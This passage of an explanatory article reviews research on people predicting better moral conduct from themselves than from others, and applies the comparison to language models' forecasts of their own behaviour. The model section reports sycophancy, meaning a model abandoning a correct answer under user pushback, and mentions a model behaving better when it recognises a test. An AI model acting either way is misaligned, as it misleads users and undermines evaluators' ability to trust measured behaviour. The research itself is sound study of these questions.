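# Self-other asymmetry in moral predictions by people and language models

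## How a moral forecast is compared with what is done

Self-other asymmetry in moral prediction is people's tendency to expect more decent conduct from themselves than from others. People say they are more likely than their peers to give to charity, to cooperate with a partner in an experiment or to vote. Psychologists have studied the pattern for decades. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer can take a few seconds to ask a model what it would do, but finding out what it does requires a test, and a good test is expensive to build for long tasks with many steps.

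Suppose 80 of 100 students say they would give to a charity collection tomorrow, but on average they expect only 60% of the group to give (the figures are invented). Both figures concern the same students and the same collection, so at least one must be wrong, but the figures alone don't show which. The students may think too well of themselves, or they may be right about themselves and too cynical about each other. Epley and Dunning (2000) designed the experiments in *Feeling "holier than thou"* around this ambiguity.

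### The better-than-average effect

The students' answers fit a much broader pattern called the better-than-average effect, in which people tend to rate their own abilities, attributes and personality traits above those of the average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations, close to what psychologists conventionally call large. It also cites a survey in which 94% of the faculty at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers.

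The effect is strongest for moral traits. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) had nearly 300 adults rate themselves and the average person on thirty traits, from 1 to 7. Participants rated themselves 6.10 on "trustworthy" and the average person 4.30, but on "sociable" they rated themselves lower, at 4.31 against 4.99. Values follow a similar pattern, though it varies by country. In the American sample of *On being better than average in values* (Elster, Bardi and colleagues, 2026), people rated themselves 5.06 out of 6 on benevolence and most others 4.54. On power, a less admired value, they rated themselves 2.99 and others 4.07. In Malaysia, the difference nearly disappeared for benevolence but remained for power.

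Such numbers do not prove self-flattery, because most people can be better than average. If 80 of the hundred students give one coin each and the rest give none, the average is 0.8 of a coin, and 80 students beat it. No more than half of a group can be above the median, but even a majority that places itself there may be reasoning well. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that such rankings are consistent with people rationally revising their beliefs as evidence comes in, and that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence. For example, suppose drivers know nothing about their own skill except whether they have had an accident. Most have not, and a clean record is some evidence of skill, so most drivers have grounds for placing themselves in the better half.

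Rating scales add another distortion. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) starts from an earlier demonstration that unbiased answers about future misfortunes can produce a pattern that looks like optimism. Suppose, for example, that ten people in a hundred will get an illness, and everyone knows who they are. Asked to rate their risk relative to the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the other ninety correctly answer that theirs is below average and choose −1. Even if the ten who will fall ill choose the maximum of +3, the mean is −0.6, so the group looks optimistic although every member is right.

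Tappin and McKay tried to remove the justifiable part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others. Someone who knows her own honesty well and that of strangers poorly will sensibly rate strangers nearer the middle of the scale. So they calculated how typical each participant's self-ratings were of the group's, and from that how much the participant could reasonably have inferred about other people. Virtually everyone still rated themselves higher relative to others than this justified, and the excess was largest for morality. This is better evidence of error than the raw gap, but the benchmark still consists of what people said about themselves. There is no agreed outside measure of how honest someone is, though researchers can observe whether she put money in the box.

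### Adding what people do

Comparing the forecasts with how often people in that situation actually give shows where the error lies. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) describes the design that he and his colleagues used. One group of respondents predicts its own behavior and that of its peers, and then an equivalent group faces the actual situation. A separate group is useful because making a forecast can change a person's behavior. For example, a student who has just told a researcher that she would give may do so to keep her word.

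A *self-forecast* is what a person or model says it would do in a described situation, given as a choice or a probability. An *other-forecast* is what the same person or model says others would do in that situation. The *measured rate* is how often the act occurs when the situation is actually carried out. The *self-other gap* is the self-forecast minus the other-forecast. The *level error* of either forecast is that forecast minus the measured rate, so it is positive if the forecast is too high and negative if it is too low.

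Dunning uses the term *holier-than-thou effect* for the finding that people predict more decent conduct from themselves than from their peers. Zell and colleagues use it for a slightly different finding, that people's forecasts of their own decent conduct exceed the measured rate. A reader of both papers can easily take evidence for one finding as evidence for the other.

Back to the invented students. Let a matched hundred face the collection, and let 50 of them give. The self-other gap is 80 − 60, or +20 points. The self-forecast has a level error of +30 and the other-forecast one of +10, so the students overrate everybody, and themselves most. With S for the self-forecast, O for the other-forecast and M for the measured rate, the relation between these numbers is

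S − O = (S − M) − (O − M).

M cancels on the right-hand side. The same gap of 20 points is therefore compatible with any measured rate at all, and with quite different verdicts on the students:

| Measured rate | Level error, self-forecast of 80% | Level error, other-forecast of 60% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | −20 | Right about themselves, too cynical about peers |
| 70% | +10 | −10 | Equally wrong about both, in opposite directions |
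| 60% | +20 | 0 | Right about peers, too rosy about themselves |
| 50% | +30 | +10 | Too rosy about both |

The signs are reversed for a harmful act. When the act is giving a stranger electric shocks on an experimenter's orders, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, a negative level error is flattering.

The wording of the other-forecast also matters, because "others" can mean a population or one person from it. People answer the two questions differently, even though the probabilities are the same: if 48% of students are honest, a student picked at random has a 48% chance of being honest. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness* (2013), Critcher and Dunning told 91 Yale undergraduates about a large survey of academic honesty. Some estimated the percentage of students who had been honest over the past month, and their average was 48%. The rest estimated the chance that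 one randomly chosen student, "LB", had been honest, and their average was 62%. If self-forecasts are the same, a researcher who asks about the population will report a self-other gap about 14 points wider than one who asks about LB. From their later experiments, Critcher and Dunning conclude that people think of conscience when they picture an individual and of social pressure when they picture a crowd.

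### Being wrong about how many and right about who

A forecast can be far off about how many people will act and still help predict which people will. Suppose the researcher follows the original hundred students instead of a matched group, and all 50 givers are among the 80 who said they would give. The self-forecast is still 30 percentage points too high, but 63% of the students who said they would give did so, compared with none of those who said they would not.

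*Ordering accuracy* is how well forecasts rank people or situations by what happens. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 (a perfectly reversed relation) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (a perfect relation). For the hundred students, r is 0.5. The other-forecast of 60% has the smaller level error but no ordering accuracy, because it is the same for every student. To rank the students, a peer would have to know something about each of them.

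If every student gave exactly half the sum she had forecast, the forecasts would be double the actual amounts but would still rank the students perfectly (r = +1). Zell and colleagues note more generally that a bias in one direction can occur alongside near-perfect rank-order accuracy. But a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses that they cite found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and objective measures of performance.

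Researchers can measure level error by comparing one group's forecasts with the actions of a matched group. To test whether forecasts rank individuals correctly, they need a forecast and an act from each person. They must therefore follow up with the forecasters, as Dunning and his colleagues did in studies of charity sales and voting, and accept the risk that making a forecast influenced the act.

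### The same comparison for a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It computes which piece of text is likely to come next and writes by repeating that step. Developers first *pretrain* it on a very large amount of text. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so a model at this stage will continue a fraudulent letter as readily as a sermon. Developers then train it to be an assistant by showing it examples of good replies and rewarding the answers that human raters or other models prefer, until it responds to users in a fairly steady character that calls itself "I".

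A behavioral evaluation is a set of situations and a rule for scoring what the model does in them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine, on topics from demographic bias to lying under pressure. They call each situation with its own measured rate a *condition*. One evaluation tests sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model answers exam questions in an academic subject, and the user pushes back against a correct answer. The measured rate is how often the model then abandons that answer. Each subject is one condition, so the evaluation yields one rate to forecast per subject.

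Blandfort and Pawar measure both ordering accuracy, as the correlation between forecasts and measured rates across conditions, and level error, as the average signed difference between them. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, how often it would cave in, it forecast 0% for every subject. Such a forecast might be nearly right in level for a model that almost never caves in, but it doesn't rank the conditions, so they give any constant forecast an ordering score of zero. They also estimate the highest correlation a forecaster could achieve, because rates measured over a limited number of runs vary partly by chance and even a perfect forecaster would miss some of that variation.

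Models are easier to study than people in two respects. A researcher can put one model through the same situation many times and measure how often it acts a certain way. A person can meet a situation for the first time only once, so a human experiment usually yields a rate only for a group. And unless a model has memory between conversations, its forecast in one can't affect what it does in the next, so the same model can serve as its own matched sample.

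"Self" could refer to the weights, the assistant character that training has produced, or the single conversation in which the question comes up. For a comparison with measured rates, the workable definition is the model with the settings used in the evaluation. The settings matter because they can change the behavior that the model is supposed to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that step-by-step reasoning does this, and they list several models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

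"Other" is just as ambiguous and can mean people in general, one average person, another named model, or AI systems as a class. Blandfort and Pawar use the last meaning. Their *generic question* asks about "capable AI agents in general" and otherwise matches the question about the model itself, so any difference between the answers comes from naming the self.

The choice of "other" affects what a gap can prove. The hundred students were forecasting one rate twice, and that is why their gap had to contain an error. A model that compares itself with people is forecasting two different rates, its own and theirs, and the arithmetic gains a term:

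self-other gap = true difference in conduct + difference between the two level errors.

Checking whether a model's self-other gap is accurate takes two measured rates, one for the model and one for whomever it was compared with. Suppose a model predicts that it would lie in 5% of cases and that people would lie in 40%. If those match the measured rates, the 35-point gap is accurate. A gap can also be accurate when a model compares itself with AI systems in general or a person compares herself with her peers, since the model may really be more honest than most and the person may really be kinder.

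A language model's prediction about its conduct is easy to confuse with the conduct itself, because both can be text. If a model is asked how often it would drop a correct chemistry answer under pressure, it predicts its conduct by writing a number. Its actual conduct is whether it keeps or drops the answer when it is given the chemistry question and told that it is wrong. The prediction and the conduct come from separate runs of the network on different inputs, and nothing in the way the program works forces them to agree. An evaluation is also only a sample of conduct, taken under test conditions. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this.

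## The view that people misjudge themselves and judge others well

When people predict that they will behave better than others, researchers disagree about which forecast is wrong. David Dunning and his colleagues argue that it is mostly the self-forecast. They say people have a fair idea of how often others do the decent thing but wrongly expect better of themselves. Epley and Dunning drew this conclusion in 2000 from four studies that compared both kinds of forecast with what people did. Participants consistently overestimated their own generosity, and their forecasts for others were considerably more accurate.

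### Forecasts and acts at Cornell

In one study, students in a large lecture class predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming American Cancer Society charity drive, and how many of their fellow students would. According to a news report reprinted in *Science Behind Holier Than Thou* (Sanidopoulos, 2010), about 250 students answered these questions about a month before the drive. Dunning reports that 83% of the students expected to buy a daffodil and that they expected 56% of their peers to buy one, while 43% actually did.

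The forecasters and the potential buyers were the same people, according to a news article by Benedict Carey. If some students bought a daffodil only because they had said they would, fewer than 43% would have bought one without being asked for a forecast, and both forecasts were further off than the 43% figure suggests.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. A player earns more by betraying, whatever the partner does, but both earn less if both betray than if both cooperate. When the Cornell researchers ran the game in the laboratory, 84% of participants said they would cooperate, and participants expected 64% of others to do so. The actual cooperation rate was 61%.

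In the voting study, students predicted the behavior of particular people they knew a little about, whereas the daffodil forecasters guessed about a crowd. Of the eligible students in a large psychology class, 90% said they would vote in a coming US presidential election. They then wrote down a few facts about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. Other students read these facts and predicted that 67% of the class would vote, and 61% did. Dunning cites the second study of the 2000 paper for both the voting figures and the Prisoner's Dilemma. One of these citations must be a mistake, and the voting study more likely belongs to a paper that he and Epley published in 2006.

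Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) reports that students expected to donate about half of the $5 they earned for taking part, and expected others to donate about $1.80. The average donation was $1.53.

| Act | Self-forecast | Forecast for other students | What happened | Level error, self | Level error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 | +13 |
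| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 | +3 |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 | +6 |
| Average gift out of $5 | about $2.50 | $1.80 | $1.53 | about +$0.97 | +$0.27 |

Every level error in the table is positive, which means the students expected too much of each other and far too much of themselves. The self-other gap therefore understates how wrong their self-forecasts were. For the daffodils, the gap is 27 points, but the self-forecast was 40 points too high.

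The donation figures appear to come from only 13 people, since the News Service reports a total of $19.89 and the average gift was $1.53. If one more participant had given the full $5 instead of nothing, the average would have risen by 38 cents, which is more than the 27-cent gap between the forecast for others and the actual average. The study is therefore weak evidence that students judged their peers accurately. It is somewhat better evidence that they overrated themselves, because they overestimated their own gifts by about a dollar.

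The forecasts about others may also have been accurate partly because of how the question was worded. In Critcher and Dunning's study of academic honesty, people's estimates were 14 points higher for one random student than for the student population. If the same difference held for daffodils, students would have put the chance that a random classmate would buy one at about 70%, which is closer to the 83% they forecast for themselves than to the 43% who bought one.

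In another experiment, students could do an onerous, time-consuming task themselves or assign it to someone else and do an easier one. For some participants the other person was a college student, and for others it was a 10-year-old girl, who would presumably have found the task very hard. Many students predicted they would take the onerous task themselves, especially to spare the girl. According to the Cornell University News Service, most of those who faced the real choice took the easier task, and they were just as likely to do so when the hard one went to the girl.

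### Helping with a spilled puzzle

If people understand others better than themselves, they should be better at predicting how a change of circumstances will affect others than how it will affect themselves. Emily Balcetis and Dunning tested this in three studies, published in print in 2013, in which some students predicted behavior and different students were put in the actual situation.

In the first study a research assistant accidentally spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The student who sees it is either alone or sitting in a group of three. Social psychologists have known since the late 1960s that people help less in groups. Each person is unsure whether to act and looks to the others for a cue, and because the others are hesitating too, nobody moves. Dunning reports these results:

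| | Alone | In a group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 |
| Forecast for other students | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Measured rate of helping | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The students predicted that being in a group would make no difference to their own behavior. For others they predicted a drop of 22 points, close to the actual drop of 27. They had read both versions of the scene, and the contrast may have hinted that the group was supposed to matter. But they had the same hint when they answered for themselves, and still predicted no effect.

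The forecasts for others were still much too high. They exceeded the measured rate by 22 points for a student alone and by 27 for one in a group. These errors are larger than those of any forecast for others in the earlier table. The predicted drop also looks less accurate in relative terms, because students expected helping to fall by less than a third and it fell by more than half. Both kinds of forecast were badly misleading about how many people would help, though the forecasts for others were less so. Students' forecasts for others were a good guide to whether a group would make a difference, but their forecasts for themselves were useless for this.

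The other two studies, described in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012), had the same pattern. In one, students watched a funny or boring video to put them in a good or bad mood, and could then give part of their fee to charity. Those in a bad mood gave 23% less. In the other, students marked their own quiz, and those who were anonymous cheated more. Forecasters expected both effects in their peers but underestimated their size. They thought that they themselves would give as much in a bad mood as in a good one, and that anonymity would not change whether they cheated.

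These results add to the daffodil study by showing that the error in self-forecasts can depend on the situation. The self-forecasts for the puzzle were about 40 points too high for a student alone and about 67 points too high for a student in a group. If the error were always 40 points, one could correct for it by subtracting 40. Because it varies, a person would need to know the effect of the group to choose the right correction.

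### Intentions for oneself, circumstances for others

Dunning attributes the difference to what people think about when they make each forecast. For example, a student asked whether she will buy a daffodil at the sale thinks of the cause, which she wants to support, and pictures herself stopping at the stall and paying. She pictures no obstacles, so she says that she will buy one. On the day, she may have no cash, be late for a class, or be walking with friends who do not stop.

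When the student is asked to predict what her classmates will do, she can't see their good intentions. She thinks instead about how such sales usually go and how busy students are, and arrives at a middling figure. That figure reflects obstacles she left out when predicting her own behavior. She could then revise the forecast for herself, since she is a busy student too, but according to Dunning, people generally don't do this.

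Epley and Dunning's last two studies concern this failure to revise. A *base rate* is how common an act is in a population, and it is normally a sensible starting point for predicting what any member will do. If 43% of a class buy daffodils, a student should have a reason for putting her own chance at 83%. Epley and Dunning found that people used base rates fairly readily when predicting others' behavior but were unwilling to use them when predicting their own. They think this accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

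Dunning calls the general tendency *misguided exceptionalism*: people have a useful understanding of human behavior but exempt themselves from it. They accept that the smell of fresh cookies weakens other people's willpower and that a crowd's opinions push others to conform, but they think of their own behavior in terms of character, plans and free choice. He cites research in which students predicting their own exam results relied too much on the score they were aiming for. When predicting someone else's result, they relied on that person's past performance, which was a better guide.

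An earlier paper by Balcetis and Dunning (2008) suggests that the exemption weakens once people are in the situation. When participants predicted who would give to charity, they attributed giving to character and attitudes. They attributed it to circumstances only after they had faced a request themselves, which was too late to improve their forecasts.

Dunning advises people to ask what others would do and expect much the same of themselves, or to leave the forecast to someone who knows them slightly. In his data, this would have reduced the average error from 40 percentage points to 13 for the daffodils and from 23 to 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But 43% of the class did buy a daffodil, and a buyer who had predicted she would was right to ignore the advice. Average rates don't show whether people can tell that they are among the exceptions, which is a question of ordering accuracy.

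The line between self and others is also less sharp than this explanation suggests. Critcher and Dunning found that people think more about conscience when they picture one stranger than when they picture a crowd. People therefore give an unknown student, identified only by initials, some of the credit they give themselves. Part of the self-other gap may come from picturing one person's mind instead of a population, whoever that person is.

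Later work by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley also gives intentions a central role. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* summarizes their experiments, in which people judged themselves more favorably than others, and the gap was larger for unethical acts than for ethical ones. People based their judgments of themselves partly on their own moral intentions. Those who ascribed more cynical motives to themselves saw less of a difference between themselves and others, as one would expect if good intentions produce the gap. The experiments did not compare these judgments with measured rates of behavior, so they cannot show whether people misjudged themselves or others.

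### How much weight an intention deserves

People can reasonably use their intentions to predict their own behavior, since those who intend to do something do it more often than those who don't. But Koehler and Poon (2006) argue that people begin with how strongly they intend to act when asked, and give this too much weight and too little to whatever makes an intention easy or hard to carry out.

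In one of their experiments, participants estimated the chance that they would take part in a later online survey for a student's research project. The researchers told some participants that their help was crucial to the project and others only that it would be useful. Those told that their help was crucial had stronger intentions to take part and gave higher forecasts, but the message made relatively little difference to how many took part. The researchers also varied whether participants would get a reminder just before the survey began. The reminder hardly affected the forecasts but substantially affected participation.

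Boasting would explain why people's forecasts were too high, but it wouldn't particularly explain why they responded to the wrong things. In this experiment, the forecasts followed the appeal, which changed what people wanted to do, while their conduct depended more on the reminder, which changed what they remembered to do. The onerous-task experiment at Cornell also fits this account. Most people would rather spare a 10-year-old than a fellow student, so involving a 10-year-old girl raised people's forecasts of their own behavior, but it didn't make the task less unpleasant.

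Koehler and Poon's account differs from Dunning's on whether people ignore obstacles. Later experiments in Ontario tested this with ordinary plans. Shoppers leaving a hardware store put their chance of finishing a home or garden project within 30 days at 92% on average. Of the 130 whom the researchers reached again, 75% said they had finished. In a telephone survey, 266 adults each named a household project or leisure activity they hoped to complete within three months. They put their chances at 67%, but 31% reported success.

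Some participants in both studies had to rate the likely obstacles and competing demands on their time before they made a forecast. Their forecasts were no lower than other participants', although the reminder should have made them more cautious if people overlook such things. The researchers also could not improve the forecasts by statistically adding the obstacles that participants had named, which suggests that people had already allowed for them. In the telephone survey, though, forecasts rose more steeply with the strength of people's intentions than actual completion did, as Koehler and Poon would predict. The hardware store evidence was weaker on this point because nearly 80% of the shoppers gave their intention the highest possible rating, which left little variation to study.

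The two accounts can be reconciled if people allow adequately for the obstacles they can name but miss those they do not recognize as obstacles. A person who plans to paint the living room knows that she may run out of paint or have visitors. She is less likely to know that two silent strangers will keep her from picking up a puzzle, or that a boring video will make her less generous. If this explanation is right, telling someone to "consider what might stop you" will do little to improve her forecast. Telling her how often people like her succeed could help more, if she is willing to apply the figure to herself.

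The Ontario results also suggest that people can make large errors without vanity. They overestimated their chances of completing leisure activities too, such as a weekend away, which have little to do with morality. The average error in the telephone survey was 36 points, almost as large as the error for the daffodils. Nearly everybody may have good intentions in moral situations, so a general tendency to trust intentions could look like moral self-flattery. The researchers did not compare these self-forecasts with forecasts for other people, so their figures don't measure the gap between the two.

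### Help that people think they do not need

The error does practical harm when it leads people to turn down help. Koehler, White and John (2011), in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities*, argue that people will underuse aids within their control if they underestimate how much those aids would help. One of their studies, as Dunning describes it, offered participants a service that gave savings tips and constantly monitored their finances. Participants thought the service would make almost no difference to whether they stayed within their monthly budget. They believed that this depended on how firmly they intended to save.

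The researchers gave the service to a random sample, who turned out to be about 11% more likely to meet their budget goals. A separate group, asked how the service would affect other people, estimated 17%, which was 6 points too high. The forecast of no effect for oneself was 11 points too low. Forecasts about others were therefore modestly more accurate here. They overstated the benefit, but they would have led people to accept the service, which was the right decision.

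Similarly, Wudarzewski found in *Great Expectations*, a University of Waterloo thesis, that participants typically benefited from a reminder but generally would not pay for one. Refusing to pay makes sense for someone who assumes she will do what she now intends to do. It also shows that people act on their self-forecasts to some extent, since someone who only wanted to impress a researcher would have no reason to turn down useful help.

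### Children, candy and culture

If people misjudge themselves because they overrate their own independence, the error should be smaller among people raised to see themselves as bound by roles and obligations. In *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) compared people from individualist cultures, which emphasize personal autonomy, with people from collectivist cultures, which emphasize the group. In three studies, individualists overestimated how well they would behave when dividing a reward, donating money or having the chance to be rude. Collectivists generally predicted their own behavior more accurately, and both groups were roughly right about their peers.

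In one of the comparisons, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would donate to other children if asked, and how many the other children would donate on average. A week later, they were asked to donate. According to Dunning, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer candies than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average exactly as many as they had predicted. Both groups had predicted their peers' donations accurately.

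British and Spanish children differ in many ways besides individualism, so this comparison alone cannot identify the cause. A fourth study addressed this problem by drawing both groups from the same culture, and the more collectivist participants again made more accurate self-forecasts. This finding is consistent with the survey by Elster and colleagues, in which the difference between self and others on benevolence nearly disappeared in Malaysia.

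It is less clear why collectivists do better. In his 2013 article, Dunning links the result to misguided exceptionalism, arguing that people who are used to thinking about social constraints remember that the constraints apply to them. The 2008 paper puts more weight on motives that differ between cultures and may bias how people see themselves. A child might predict a small gift because she knows she will want the candy, or because she has learned not to boast. Either would make her forecast more accurate, but only the first is self-knowledge. The same children made the forecasts and later gave, so the difference could also come from a stronger wish to keep one's word in some cultures.

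The cross-cultural studies repeated the original finding among individualists in new situations, and the puzzle, mood and cheating studies also repeated it, but Dunning coauthored all of them. A PubMed search found no independent replication of the 2000 studies, though PubMed mainly indexes biomedical research and a wider search of psychology journals might find one. Research from outside Dunning's group, including Koehler and Poon's work and the Ontario surveys, supports the claim that people overrate their own future conduct. The claim that they judge others well depends more on the Cornell studies, and other researchers have found situations where people expect too little of one another.

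## The view that people are too cynical

The gap between what people expect of themselves and of others could also come from a mistake about others. The psychologist Dale Miller thinks people assume that self-interest drives most of what others do. Ylikoski (2022) explains in *Understanding the norm of self-interest* that Miller regards this assumption as a widely accepted but pseudo-scientific folk theory. The assumption also has academic support. Critcher and Dunning point out that modern economic theory treats all behavior as self-interested, and that evolutionary biologists have traced selfishness to the gene.

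Miller and Rebecca Ratner tested the idea in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998). They found, for example, that people overestimated how much a cash payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. But they compared these estimates with what the peers said they were willing to do. If people overrate their own generosity, as Epley and Dunning found, some of those who said they would give blood without payment would not have turned up. The result shows that people think others care more about money than others say they do, but it doesn't show whether the estimates or the self-reports are more accurate.

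### Other people's reasons for working

Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, found the same assumption in people's ideas about work. He distinguishes *extrinsic* incentives, such as pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager, from *intrinsic* ones, such as learning new things and doing something worthwhile. He cites a survey of 486 people preparing for the American law school admission test. Of these, 64% said they wanted to study law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them, but only 12% thought this was true of their peers. Most (62%) thought their peers were pursuing law for the money.

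In Heath's first experiment, 74 business students at the University of Chicago ranked eight incentives by how much each mattered to them. They then predicted the average rankings of their classmates, of managers at Citibank and of Citibank's customer service representatives. He had real rankings to check the predictions against, and offered $10 to anyone whose predictions correlated with them at more than 0.30 on average.

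Only 22% of the students ranked an extrinsic incentive first for themselves, while 32% expected their classmates to do so, 54% expected the managers to and 85% expected the service representatives to. On average, the students predicted that the representatives would rank pay, security, benefits and praise in the top four places. The representatives actually ranked developing their skills first, doing something worthwhile second, pay seventh and praise last.

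The students therefore had poor ordering accuracy for strangers. Their predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.47 for classmates, −0.02 for managers and −0.30 for service representatives. About half of them expected to win the $10, but only 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else shared their priorities, 62% would have won. That assumption reverses Dunning's advice, which is to predict your own behavior from what you expect of others.

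Heath still compared predictions with what people reported about their own motives, and a service representative who works mainly for the pay may not like to say so. He reports that the bias remained in a second study that controlled for self-flattery. But rankings of motives don't measure conduct, so to find out whether people underestimate others' honesty, researchers have to give someone a chance to be dishonest.

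### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar place, claimed to have found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and three business cards with a fictitious owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

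Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The reporting rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15, and the rate rose again.

They then asked 299 people without special expertise to predict the rates for the United States, with a cash bonus for the most accurate. They put the same questions to 279 leading academic economists.

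| Money in the wallet | Public's forecast, US | Economists' forecast, US | Wallets reported, US, UK and Poland together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 61% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% |

The last column covers three countries and the forecasts cover only one, so the differences between them are approximate. But the rate rose with the amount of money in all three countries, while 64% of non-experts predicted that it would fall and 18% that it would rise. Economists did somewhat better, with 49% predicting a fall and 29% a rise.

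These forecasters weren't too cynical on average. Across the three wallets, they expected 64% of people to report one, and 60% did. But they expected reporting to fall as the amount of money increased, and it rose. They overestimated by about 27 percentage points how many people would report an empty wallet, and underestimated by about 17 how many would report one with $94.15 in it. In the spilled-puzzle study, students' average forecasts for others were too high by much more, but they correctly fell when there was a group.

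Cohn and colleagues looked for selfish reasons why people might return fuller wallets. Security cameras, witnesses and state laws on lost property, which might have made employees fear punishment, did not explain the effect of money. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the cash, so employees had generally not emailed the owner and kept the money. People in surveys did not expect a larger reward for returning more money.

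Two other motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief, fit the results better. The researchers left the key out of some wallets, and employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report these. A key is useful only to its owner, so the difference suggests concern for the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. The forecasters gave little weight to this reluctance. They expected self-interest to grow with the sum and concern for the owner to fade.

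The forecasts were all about other people, so they show how inaccurate people were about others but not whether they would have predicted the same of themselves. The setting may also have encouraged honesty. The employees were at work, and a stranger had just asked them to take care of the wallet. Someone who finds a wallet on a path with nobody around might be more tempted to keep it.

Laboratory experiments show the same pessimism about small lies. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, managers predicted that 55% of people would lie in a die-rolling game, 25 percentage points above the true rate. The general public also guessed far too high. The more pessimistic managers more strongly favored strict measures such as surveillance, so this error can affect how they treat their staff. In *Mis-Nudging Morality*, people likewise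 expected participants to be selfish when deciding how much money to take, but on average participants took a fair amount.

### Being too hard on oneself

People can also expect too little of themselves. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students in Toronto 15 tedious sums and promised them $5 for getting at least ten right. They told the students that, because of a software glitch, pressing the space bar would show the answer. The students believed no one would know if they pressed it. Another group saw the same sums one at a time and said whether they would reveal each answer in that situation.

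On average, the forecasters predicted that they would cheat on 4.82 of the 15 sums, but the people who took the test cheated on 0.96. The level error was almost four sums, in the unflattering direction. The comparison included only 39 people, but a larger pilot study found a similar result when forecasters made one overall prediction instead of fifteen.

The researchers think the forecasters failed to imagine how they would feel. The students wore sensors, which they thought had stopped recording. Those who had the chance to cheat showed more physical signs of emotion than those who only made forecasts, and across the two groups, people with stronger responses cheated less or predicted less cheating. This is weak evidence that emotion kept them honest, because the correlation combines predicted and actual cheating. It would appear to some extent if taking a test were simply more stressful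 than answering questions about one. Teper, Tullett and colleagues again found that forecasters predicted too much cheating in a later paper, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, and examined whether people misjudge how they will feel.

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould do not think their result contradicts Epley and Dunning's. In their view, people are bad at predicting their emotions, and emotions can make them behave either better or worse. For example, guilt might stop someone from pressing the space bar, and embarrassment might stop her from getting up to help with a spilled puzzle. She would leave both feelings out of her forecasts, so she would judge herself too harshly in the first case and too generously in the second.

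In *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, Bø and Sjåstad (2024) repeated the cheating study with far more people. Their paper is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had any results. They recruited members of the public online, in Canada for the first experiment and the United States for the second.

| Attempt | Participants in the experiment | Outcome |
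|---|---|---|
| Math task, Canada | 1,839 | Replicated: predicted cheating well above actual cheating, d = 0.69 |
| "Mind game", Canada | Same experiment | Not replicated, φ = 0.03 |
| Math task, US | 1,381 | Replicated, d = 0.72 |
| Attempt to correct the forecasts, US | Same experiment | No improvement, d = 0.01 |

The statistic d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and φ is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so the values of 0.03 and 0.01 mean practically no difference. In a mind game, players make a choice in their heads and later report whether it matched a random result. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can estimate how many people lied from how far the reported successes exceed chance.

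The math result held in two countries and outside the laboratory, so the electrodes in Toronto can't have caused it. But it did not extend to another way of cheating, and Bø and Sjåstad conclude that the effect is robust for this task only. The reason may be a feature of the task that has little to do with morality. People who have to earn $5 by adding numbers may start on a sum, find that they can do it, and so no longer need the answer, while forecasters who only look at the sum may picture themselves giving up.

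In both experiments, participants also predicted that others would cheat much more than they themselves would. They showed the usual holier-than-thou effect even though they overestimated their own cheating. If the self-forecast was above the measured rate and the forecast for others was higher still, the forecast for others had the larger error. Epley and Dunning found the same kind of self-other gap, but with the larger error in the self-forecasts. In the mind game, self-forecasts roughly matched conduct, so a similar gap would mean that nearly all of the error was about others.

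### One student or the whole student body

After their honesty survey, Critcher and Dunning tested which acts people predict differently when asked about one random student rather than students in general. They asked 307 Cornell undergraduates about ten things students might do in the next 30 days. Some estimated the percentage of students who would do each one, and others estimated the chance that a randomly chosen student would.

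| Act | Percentage of students | Chance for one random student |
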